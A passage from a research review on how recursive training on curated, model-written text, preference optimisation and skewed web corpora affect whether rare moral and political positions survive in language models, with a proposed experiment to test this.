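A calculation shows how strong the preference has to be. Let both groups give their own side $s$ times the weight of the other side, with many candidates and perfect fit. The first group's position survives only if

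$$q > \frac{1}{1+s}$$

and, as long as the second group's position survives too, its share settles at

$$\frac{q(s+1) - 1}{s-1}$$

If people on each side are only twice as likely to pick a text from their own side, the minority must make more than a third of all choices to keep its position. If they are 20 times as likely, 5% of the choices is just enough. A group that makes 10% of the choices would keep its position at 5.8% with a twentyfold preference, but would lose it with a twofold preference.

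Under the averaging that Zhao and colleagues studied, the same people's moral position would disappear whenever they made up less than half of the curators. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons is closer to averaging, since it gives each text one score, whereas letting different judges choose in turn is closer to the quota arrangement.

Quotas do not protect every position. Under the assumptions of Falahati and colleagues, any output that neither group rates close to the top vanishes, so a small third group with no choices of its own would lose its position. The assumptions also rule out a compromise that appeals to both groups. In the calculation above, a view such as "eating meat is acceptable if the animals lived well" would spread if each group gave it somewhat more than half the weight of its own favourite, and it could then displace the original positions.

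Filters are much harsher when applied one after the other. In an earlier paper, *The Alignment Game* (2025), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues studied a setup in which the model's owner filters the outputs first and the public chooses from what remains, while the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. If the owner and the public shared any favourite outputs, only those survived. Otherwise, the owner's favourites survived and the public could only choose among them. The owner's power depends partly on the assumption that each new model matches the owner's selection exactly. Still, many real pipelines use a similar order, applying safety filters and reward models before users see anything. Users who value a position cannot choose it if an earlier filter has removed it.

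The same paper proves that, when owner and public disagree, no mechanism of this type can simultaneously keep what only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the first model.

### Preferences that follow the model

Curators may also come to like what the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represented users' taste as a list of numbers that moves slightly towards the model's average output after every round. Without human data, an output with a large enough initial lead takes over completely, and users' taste settles on it too. Which output wins depends on where the model and the users started. A position held by a few people could lose its supporters among the curators as it becomes rarer in the model's answers, which would make quotas less protective.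 Wei and colleagues modelled only one shared taste and left separate groups of users to future work.

With enough human data, the model and the users always reach the same final state, wherever they start. The proof requires more than 95% human data even if the most favoured text has only twice the selection weight of the least favoured. The experiments suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary. Wei and colleagues ran an image generator for 20 rounds with much stronger preferences. Without real images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when users initially preferred them, and the same happened with cats when users initially preferred cats. With 90% real images, all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

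They repeated the experiment with text, using GPT-2 and news articles on four topics. When simulated users preferred sport and the model trained only on the articles they picked, sport made up over 90% of its output by the tenth round. Adding human articles reduced this share, but GPT-2 did not reproduce the proportions in its training data. World news made up a quarter of the human articles but only 12% of the output, even when 90% of the training data was human. A small language model can therefore fall far short of the perfect fit that the theory assumes.

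Wei and colleagues also tested which human data a developer should add. To protect four image classes, they made each about 24% of the real images. All four then stayed above the 8% target when only a third of the training data was real, whereas they all fell below it when half the data was real but spread evenly over the ten classes. The approach worked less well for text. Raising world news to about 44% of the human articles brought it to 14% of the output, just short of the 15% target.

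To keep the position at 5% in the meat example, a developer would have to choose human texts so that 27% of them condemn meat if human text made up a tenth of each round, or 7.4% if it made up half. The chosen texts would no longer represent what people write, and the developer would have to know in advance which positions the filter disfavours.

Other companies' filters also matter when models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two such models whose users can have different preferences. More curation by a single model's users always brings it closer to what they want, but with two models the effect can weaken or reverse, because changing one model alters the other's outputs, which the first then trains on. A developer who curates in favour of a rare position might therefore not get the intended result.

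### Repeated preference training in language models

Experiments with larger language models give some support to the theory's claim that selection causes the change. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, and then trained a series of models on their predecessors' outputs. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. When the researchers used SFT without a filter, the trait usually stayed about as strong or faded. When they trained on free-form documents, it grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs.

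Repeated DPO had a different effect. In every cycle, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's answers as rejected, which imitates users who always prefer the newer version. When each cycle continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew stronger in many runs, sometimes to an extreme. These traits mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model.

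The KL penalty is a likely explanation. Roe and colleagues measured it from the model that began each cycle, so the reference moved along with the model in the continuing series, much as it does in repeated curation. Restarting kept the reference fixed. Restarting from an early model might therefore be a useful safeguard against selection, and it requires no additional human text. But the experiment measured how strongly a model showed a trait that the researchers had given it, not whether a position with a small default share survives when the training disfavours it.

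### Filters that reward a rare position

Selection can favour rare positions. Filters in Riis's model can sustain rich structure by rewarding it, and a developer could likewise reward answers that condemn eating meat.

A fixed reward would overshoot, however. If condemning texts carried twice the normal weight instead of half, ten rounds of replace would raise them from 5% to 98%. A position stays near a chosen share only if its selection weight falls as it becomes more common and rises as it becomes rarer. Quotas for groups of curators have this effect, and so could a reward for novelty, if it measures new positions and not just new wording.

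Riis also notes that a filter can test whether computer code or a mathematical proof is correct, but in open-ended prose it may reinforce what editors and readers already prefer. Moral questions mostly resemble the open-ended case, and a filter for "quality" could easily reflect the judge's own moral views.

The experiments by Ferbach, Wei and Roe and their colleagues used image classes, news topics and personality traits. Most of the theory assumes that selection weights stay steady over many rounds. No one has tested whether real judges weight moral positions this steadily, or how large those weights are. A developer could estimate the weight for a single round by labelling each candidate's moral position and comparing the shares before and after filtering. If 5% of the candidates condemn eating meat but only 2.6% of the kept answers do, the filter gives those answers about half the weight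 it gives the others.

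## Experiments that track stances during training on model-written text

Researchers can test whether training disfavours a moral position by labelling the model's answers at several points during training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) for one pass through fine-tuning and preference training. Two other groups tracked political slant over ten or more rounds of self-training and kept human text in some of their runs.

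### Fine-tuning on another model's answers

Bhatia and colleagues built a question set, V-PRISM, from PRISM, the collection of prompts also used in the Olmo 3 measurements. They rephrased the prompts as questions, removed purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty, for a total of 550.

At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The average over a topic's 250 answers gave the stance distribution. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o's labels. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers. (The "drift" in the paper's title means any change in stance, whether or not chance caused it.)

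To compare two popular datasets, the researchers fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from prompts with examples drawn from a set of 175 human-written ones.

The models' stances changed early in training and followed the stances in the data. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 0.38. The share came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps, or roughly 70,000 of the 767,000 examples the model saw in three passes. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets leaned the same way as these shifts. Among examples related to the V-PRISM topics, 72% in WildChat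 were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach values, but the new models took on much of the stance of the models that wrote their training answers.

A model that refuses to discuss abortion and a model that sets out several positions fairly would both count as neutral, although only the second expresses any of those positions. Bhatia and colleagues looked at 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If that sample is typical, about 45% of the relevant WildChat examples are refusals.

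Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the experiment does not cleanly compare human and synthetic data. People wrote WildChat's prompts and a model wrote most of Alpaca's, but WildChat is also more than five times as large. A clean comparison would need people and a model to answer the same prompts.

### Preference pairs with and without a difference in stance

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on preference data, using three methods. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, which they ran with a KL penalty. The second was DPO. The third, SimPO, drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$:

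$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{a}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, $a$ is a scaling factor and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Once the lead exceeds this margin, widening the lead improves the training objective less and less.

Stances changed much less during preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, than during fine-tuning. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take similar stances and differ in style, so they give the model little signal about which stance to prefer. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which seems to understate them for some topics. On climate action, SimPO with UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, mostly by displacing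 neutral answers. Changes of that size would add up quickly over repeated rounds of training if each round moved stances in the same direction.

The researchers also tested pairs that do differ in stance. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always chosen in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other. The table gives the change in the share of the *chosen* stance for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

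| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO changed stances the most. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it amplifies stances the fine-tuned model already favours and moves the model only part of the way towards others. The immigration results fit this conclusion, but the abortion results do not. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 10% of answers or less and ended at 90% or more. One round of one-sided preference training can therefore turn a rare stance into the default.

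The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its margin. They confirmed that PPO changed stances more when they weakened the penalty. But they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger updates.

PPO did not always preserve stances either. For models first trained on Alpaca, the paper's appendix reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when the chosen answers expressed opposition. These figures need checking, because the appendix prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models, which suggests a copying error in at least one table.

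The labels were also unreliable for one topic. When DPO favoured answers opposing racism, the share that GPT-4o labelled as supporting "racism" rose by 0.18. GPT-4o may have counted taking the problem of racism seriously as supporting the topic. A similar mistake on a moral question could make a position seem more common when the model had only changed how it described the issue.

### Political slant over ten generations

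Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked political slant through repeated training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote an equally large set of articles, and the researchers trained the next model on those, repeating the process for ten generations. They labelled each new article as left, centre or right using a classifier they had trained on other articles from the same collection. On human-written test articles, the classifier scored 0.92 out of 1 on macro F1, a standard accuracy measure.

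Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's articles were 48% centrist and 47% right-leaning, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles did not balance the output, and 54% of the first model's articles leaned right. Without human text in later rounds, this share rose to 68% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly a third throughout, so left-leaning articles, which had made up a third of the human text, must have become very rare.

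Keeping human articles in the training data reversed the trend. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in every round, 41.9% of the tenth model's articles leaned right. When they instead accumulated all earlier data, 42.7% did. The results may be close because human articles made up a similar share of the accumulated data by then, about an eleventh. Both figures are nearer to an even one-third share than the first model's 54%. This fits Hardt's argument that a lasting share of human data pulls a model back towards the human distribution.

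In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 only on articles from centrist outlets and again kept 10% of them in each round. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% in the first model to 88.2% in the tenth, so the model was moving *towards* its human data. The researchers concluded that keeping human data had failed to prevent bias from growing, but the safeguard may have worked as the theory predicts, by pulling the model towards a one-sided set of articles. Wang and colleagues did not test accumulation in this setting.

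One possible explanation for the growth of right-leaning output in the balanced experiment is that the models always chose the most likely next token when writing the articles, instead of sampling. Like a very low sampling temperature, this can turn a slight preference for right-leaning continuations into a fixed choice. In a later version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also report simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, a result that drift could not produce.

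Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for separate causes of the changes in political slant and text quality. Across 66 saved versions of GPT-2, they found 3,243 of 9,216 neurons whose weights changed along with political slant and 1,033 whose weights changed along with text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups, which they take as evidence of different mechanisms. If the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance, so the overlap gives little sign of a shared mechanism. However, these correlations cannot show what causes either change.

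Without human data, the text itself deteriorated, which makes the slant harder to interpret. By the tenth generation, articles were largely incoherent, although their perplexity had fallen because repetitive text is easy to predict. Even the first model, writing about Donald Trump's immigration policy, repeated several times that "it is a position that he has held for years". The classifier rated that article as centrist with 99.6% confidence, but it was trained on professional journalism, and its accuracy on repetitive machine text is unknown. The 66 versions also provide only one series for each of the six conditions, so the differences between conditions are partly due to chance.

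### Fewer extremes behind a steady average

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether the properties of the human text change the effects of repeated training. They ran series of 20 generations, each of which started from one of four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. After the first generation, each model trained on 4,000 posts from a growing pool. The researchers then added new model-written and human posts to the pool, varying the proportion of each.

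The effect of the proportion of synthetic text depended on the source. With general Twitter posts, variety of meaning and text quality hardly fell when a sixteenth of the new posts were synthetic. They fell further at an eighth and a quarter, and the decline levelled off at about half. Variety and quality also fell with one collection of Reddit posts, but fell little with another. With Wikipedia text, they fell most at intermediate proportions.

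To explain such differences, Kovač and colleagues divided four of their datasets into 800 clusters and ran two series on each. Clusters with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and variety. Those with higher-quality text lost less of both, and those with more varied meaning tended to hold their quality better. A developer who picks human text for its varied wording may therefore be choosing the wrong kind of variety. However, these findings are correlations, and none concerns moral positions.

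The researchers also trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter. Properties of the human text from one source rarely predicted changes in what the model wrote for another; only 3 of 21 significant relationships crossed between sources. The experiment did not test whether moral views behave in the same way, but if they do, keeping a diverse set of philosophy essays might do little for the range of views in a chatbot's everyday advice.

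To study political slant, Kovač and colleagues used tweets that US senators posted in 2021. They made five human datasets, in which the share of tweets from the left-leaning half of the collection ranged from 0% to 100%. A language model scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). When the human tweets leaned strongly left or right, the average slant moved towards neutral over the generations. A moderate left slant grew, and a moderate right slant turned into a left one.

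Tweets expressing the rarer views, at both extremes, became less common, while neutral tweets became more common and moderate tweets on each side kept roughly their original shares. The averages do not show this change. In a hypothetical set where 10% of tweets score 5, another 10% score 95 and the rest score 50, the average is 50, and it stays 50 if both extremes disappear.

The sampling settings could explain some of the loss. The models wrote at a high temperature of 1.5, which favours variety, but the settings excluded any token less than a fifth as probable as the most likely one. If a single word decided between two positions, and the rarer position had a probability of 5%, the model would never write the word for it. The effect is weaker in longer texts, because a position can emerge through many small choices.

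Kovač and colleagues do not report the proportion of synthetic posts in the political experiment, so it is unclear how much new human text failed to protect the extremes. The direction of change also differs from the GPT-2 experiment, where right-leaning text increased. Repeated training seems to have no fixed political direction, and the outcome depends on the starting model, the human text and how each model samples its output.

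### A direct test of rare moral positions

None of these experiments follows a rare moral position through several rounds while human text stays in the training data. Roe and colleagues come fairly close with their tests of cynicism about human nature, but they kept no human text and measured the strength of the trait, not how often it appeared. As a next step, they propose fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset between rounds of DPO.

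A direct test could work as follows. The design is a proposal, and the numbers in it are calculations based on the earlier results.

**Planted positions.** Researchers would collect 1,000 short human answers to each of 24 moral questions. On each question, one position would make up 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the answers, with six questions at each level. For each question at the 0.5% level, the five answers taking that position would come from five different people. A second version of the dataset would swap the common and rare positions, to separate the effect of a position's rarity from the effect of its content. Some questions should concern invented practices, because a base model has already read a great deal about real ones such as eating meat.

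Models would train under four data conditions: replace, accumulate, a fixed human share of 10% and a fixed human share of 50%. Each condition would run once without a filter and once with a judge that keeps the best of four answers, which makes eight groups. A ninth group would train repeatedly on the human answers alone, a control that *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) used in a study of bias and synthetic biographies. All groups should see the same amount of text in each round and start each round from the same base model, so that views can pass from one round to the next only through the data.

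**Rounds and repeats.** Ten rounds would be enough to see large effects. By then, under replace, drift alone would remove a position that starts with five texts in 42% of series, as in the meat example, and one that starts with ten texts in 18%. Each condition also needs several independent series. In one experiment by Roe and colleagues, a trait grew stronger when the first model had trained on 24 examples but nearly disappeared when it had trained on 26. When they repeated the 24-example case with ten different random seeds, the trait never grew. Five series per condition would require 450 rounds of fine-tuning. This is feasible with small models, since Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 series of 20 generations for their main analysis alone.

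Models should write their training answers at a temperature of 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, so that sampling itself does not disfavour rare positions. A few extra series with ordinary sampling settings would show how much these settings matter.

The main measure is each position's default share. With 1,600 answers per question, researchers could detect a fall in the average share of the six rarest positions from 0.5% to 0.25%. If a position did not appear in 1,600 answers, its share would almost certainly be below 0.2%. People would have to check the judge's labels for rare positions.

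Researchers should also test steerability by asking the model to defend each position and having people who hold that position rate the defense. Counting the different reasons given for each position would show whether one stock argument had replaced several. To measure selection directly, they would record each position's share before and after the judge's choice in every round.

These experiments should report perplexity on new human texts for each position as well as overall, to see whether the overall figure hides the loss of rare positions.

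Even a clear result would apply most directly to fine-tuning small models. In pretraining, even a rare position may appear in many texts, so selection would be the greater danger. Researchers would have to test its effects with the filters that developers use.

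## Whose moral views human-written data contains

Human-data anchoring pulls a model toward the mix of moral views in the text the developer has kept, which can differ greatly from the mix among people. If 30% of people hold a view but only 2% of the texts on the question express it, perfect anchoring restores the view to 2%. Using a larger share of human data in each training round, or adding more text from the same source, still only brings the model closer to 2%.

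A view can lose this much ground without anyone trying to suppress it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who hold the view are half as likely as others to be online, and that those who are online publish a third as much. Crawlers (programs that collect web pages) pick up half as much of what they publish, because of its language or because it sits behind a login. A quality filter then keeps their texts four-sevenths as often as other texts. Each step multiplies the ratio between texts that express the view and all other texts:

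$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{1}{49}$$

One text for every 49 others is 2%.

| Stage | View's share |
|---|---|
| All people | 30% |
| People online | 17.6% |
| Published text | 6.7% |
| Crawled text | 3.4% |
| Text that passes the filter | 2.0% |

Anchoring can even make such a view rarer. Suppose a model expresses it in 10% of its answers, perhaps because a representative group of people wrote the example answers it was trained on. If the developer then adds 10% web text to each round of self-training, Hardt's formula gives a share of 4.8% after ten rounds, and the share keeps falling toward 2%.

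### What large web corpora contain

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages. The archive probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* It may therefore include a sermon on a church's website but not the argument about it in a private chat group. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) point out in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* that some people are less likely to use the internet, or to publish where AI companies can collect their writing. Most of them live outside "WEIRD" countries (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic).

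Much of the archive is in English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 36% of pages with enough text to analyse were only in English and another 25% combined English with another language. English made up a larger share of the training data for some earlier models. Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, put it at 93% for OpenAI's models of the time.

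Few of the web pages in a model's training corpus contain an opinion. The least-linked 99% of websites hold about 70% of the pages, and Visokay and colleagues' examples of these sites include a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor. A model therefore learns about moral opinions from a small part of its corpus.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training datasets and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

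| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of Olmo 3, more heavily filtered | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | SFT of Olmo 3 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
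| Dolci DPO | DPO of Olmo 3 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the fine-tuning data, where the ratio is six to one. Other language models generated much of that data, so the ratio may partly reflect their political leanings. A developer who kept this dataset as an anchor would also preserve that ratio.

The exact percentages are uncertain because nearly all the documents are neutral, so even a low error rate can greatly inflate the political count. On a test set of news articles, the labelling models wrongly classified 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. They must make fewer mistakes on recipes and product pages, but even a 2% error rate on neutral documents would account for a third of the documents labelled political in Dolma 3. The models also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones.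 The direction of the imbalance is more certain, since a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets gave the same result for three of the datasets. Ceron and colleagues did not compare the datasets with opinion polls, so the ratios do not measure how far the text departs from public opinion.

Filtering seems to change this balance little. Dolmino 3 contains less political text of both kinds than Dolma 3, but in almost the same ratio. On eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. But a filter can remove a rare view without changing the balance between two common ones. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, point out that such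 a list also works against marginalised groups trying to reclaim a slur.

### Who writes and labels the examples

Far fewer people shape the later stages of training. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used about 40 contractors. Anchoring a model to the contractors' example answers and judgements ties it to that group's views, or to the guidelines the developer gave them.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tested whose moral judgements match those in Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday actions labelled by how acceptable they are. They asked 612 volunteers from around the world to re-rate 300 of its examples, then compared each group's average ratings with the original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for people from English-speaking countries and 0.74 for people with a college education, but 0.54 for people from African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for Latin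 Americans.

Sample size explains part of this gap. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per example and Latin America fewer than one, and an average of so few ratings correlates poorly with any other measure. The correlation was 0.75 for people from Confucian countries such as China and Japan, even with fewer than two ratings per example, so the results do not divide cleanly between Western and non-Western countries. Differences in sample size also weaken the evidence for a skew toward the young. The correlation was 0.74 for people in their twenties and 0.64 for people in their sixties, but the younger group gave 20 times as many ratings.

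### Skew in the models' answers

Many more studies survey models than examine their training data. These surveys measure the combined result of pretraining text, example answers, preference labels, safety training and question wording, so a skewed answer does not prove that the corpus was skewed. Bhatia and colleagues found that a single round of DPO made a rare stance on abortion the default, although the pretraining corpus had not changed.

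Whether anchoring can help depends on what caused the skew. Mixing in a broader range of human text may reduce a skew that came from a small group of labellers, but mixing in more of the pretraining text will preserve one that came from that text.

Recent models are still skewed. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini ten personal dilemmas on behalf of users from ten countries, and compared the advice with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their values. The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. For Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes of the country.

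Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They placed the models on a map that arranges countries by their values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, four of them Chinese, were all in the half of the map for self-expression values rather than survival values, as earlier GPT models had been. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

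Nguyen and Ahmad warn against reading much into a model's exact position. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from sampling and wording was greater than the spread between models. Models that all lean the same way will be hard to tell apart, so this comparison casts more doubt on the differences between models than on the lean they share.

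They also doubt that training data explain the lean, since the Chinese models and an Arabic-focused one did not move toward Chinese or Arab values. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the Arabic-focused model was one of the two without a position and every question was in English, which may draw on the English part of a model's training text.

"Western" is too broad a label for the models' moral views. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models' judgments of 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models were harsher than Americans about cruelty, unfairness and coercion, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and degrading acts. For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from the American average than the less capable ones.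 Kirgis could not determine which stage of training caused these differences.

Ceron and colleagues come closest to linking a model's training data to its answers. Across the eight policy issues, the stances in a model's training data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the model's own. But the pretraining datasets are so similar that a model's stances would probably correlate almost as well with a dataset it wasn't trained on. Eight issues are also too few to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning when both kinds of data lean toward the same stances.

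### Model-written text in the human share

Models write a growing share of the web text that developers count as human. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl through an AI detector. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, examined only articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

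| Study | Text examined | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | about half |

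The estimates of 10% and 33% both describe English pages in the same archive and rely on the same detector, Open Pangram. Much of the difference probably arises because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and adjusted for AI writing that detectors miss, whereas Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the overall share has been rising by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

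In a calculation made for this reference, a developer takes 10% of each round's training data from a web crawl in which 24% of the text comes from models like the one in training, so the true human share is 7.6%. For the less accurate model in the earlier example, a view found in 0.5% of human texts would settle at 0.12% of answers instead of 0.14%. If half the crawl came from models, it would settle at 0.08%. The real loss may be smaller, because estimates of model-written text include pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, which usually preserves the author's opinion.

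A developer could collect less AI text by choosing which sites to use. About 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites contain AI text, compared with 30% on .com sites. It is also rarer on the most-linked sites (12%) than on the least-linked ones (28%). But the least-linked sites include personal pages and local organisations, so favouring the most-linked sites would replace ordinary people's writing with that of institutions.

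Removing the texts that a detector flags as model-written carries a similar risk. People must have written nearly all pages from before ChatGPT, yet Open Pangram flagged about 1% of them. Random errors at that rate would do little harm, but a view could lose a much larger share of its texts if its supporters write in a style that the detector mistakes for a model's.

Archives from before November 2022 contain hardly any chatbot text. It is best to select this text by crawl date, since only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date. However, old archives still have the same authors and gaps, and they contain no opinions about later events. Jarvis and colleagues worry about "value-lock", in which models keep repeating outdated attitudes after a social movement has begun to change them. A model anchored for decades to text from 2021 would be an extreme case.

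In smaller languages, even old archives are not entirely human-written. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages (those with little digital text). Much of it seems to be low-quality English content translated into many languages at once to earn advertising money. A developer who anchors a model to such text may therefore preserve the language without preserving its speakers' moral views.

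### Whether collapse harms low-resource communities most

In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (ICML 2026), Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will reach low-resource communities first and hurt them most. These are communities that have little text online, or that lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models. In *Position Paper*, Vanmassenhove (2025) similarly warns of a loss of linguistic diversity.

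Jarvis and colleagues note that poorer communities' languages and opinions are rare in the data, and that these communities can less easily afford to collect more human text. They also expect the amount of AI text in a language to increase with the number of its speakers, and the amount of human text to increase with those speakers' wealth. Poorer communities would then have the highest proportion of AI text. Some might have to publish AI text in their own language to keep it visible in the training data.

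The claim about rarity has good theoretical support, since drift is strongest where few texts express a view. Jarvis and colleagues also fairly object that Schaeffer and colleagues' timescale for total collapse assumes all the text on the internet, so it offers no reassurance about a community with a few thousand documents.

The paper's own data add little. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages before and after adding generated sentences. Perplexity was higher for languages such as Albanian and Indonesian than for English, and it fell after the generated sentences were added. However, GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, so high perplexity shows that a language is unfamiliar to GPT-2, not that its speakers' text is disappearing. A model can also usually predict its own text easily. The largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which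 are not the least-resourced languages. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and the caption and main text give different numbers of sentences.

The forecast by Jarvis and colleagues about AI text does not fit the broad pattern so far. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English-only pages but on only 17% of pages without English. The second figure combines German and Japanese with the smallest languages, so it does not show how common AI text is in any one community's language. The findings on machine translation suggest that some small languages may already be in the position that Jarvis and colleagues fear.

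The paper also cites Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment on political slant, but in that experiment a small share of the original articles reversed the trend, which suggests that a modest archive can help. Jarvis and colleagues call for protected collections of text known to be written by humans, and note that these exist mainly for languages that already have plenty of data.

No experiment in the paper measures moral views. Preserving a language also may not preserve the opinions of its speakers. For example, an archive of Swahili newspapers might keep a model fluent in Swahili while leaving out the opinions of most Swahili speakers.

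### Raising the share of missing views

A developer who knows that a view is underrepresented can give its texts more weight. To raise the view in the opening example from 2% to 30%, each of its texts would have to count 21 times. In a set of 1,000 human texts, the 20 that express the view would then count as much as 420. This weight exactly reverses the losses in the table. "Training toward a target share for each position" discusses whether 30% is the right aim.

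Giving those 20 texts extra weight, like repeating them, adds no new arguments. The people who wrote them are also unusual among supporters of the view, since they were online, chose to publish and wrote in a way that passed the filter.

New writing from people who are underrepresented on the web would address both problems, but it is expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to produce the text in existing training sets would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Volunteers cost less, but they tend to come from the groups that already write most of the web. Santy and colleagues attracted volunteers from 87 countries by showing them how their moral judgements compared with other people's, yet about 70% of the acceptability ratings came from English-speaking countries.

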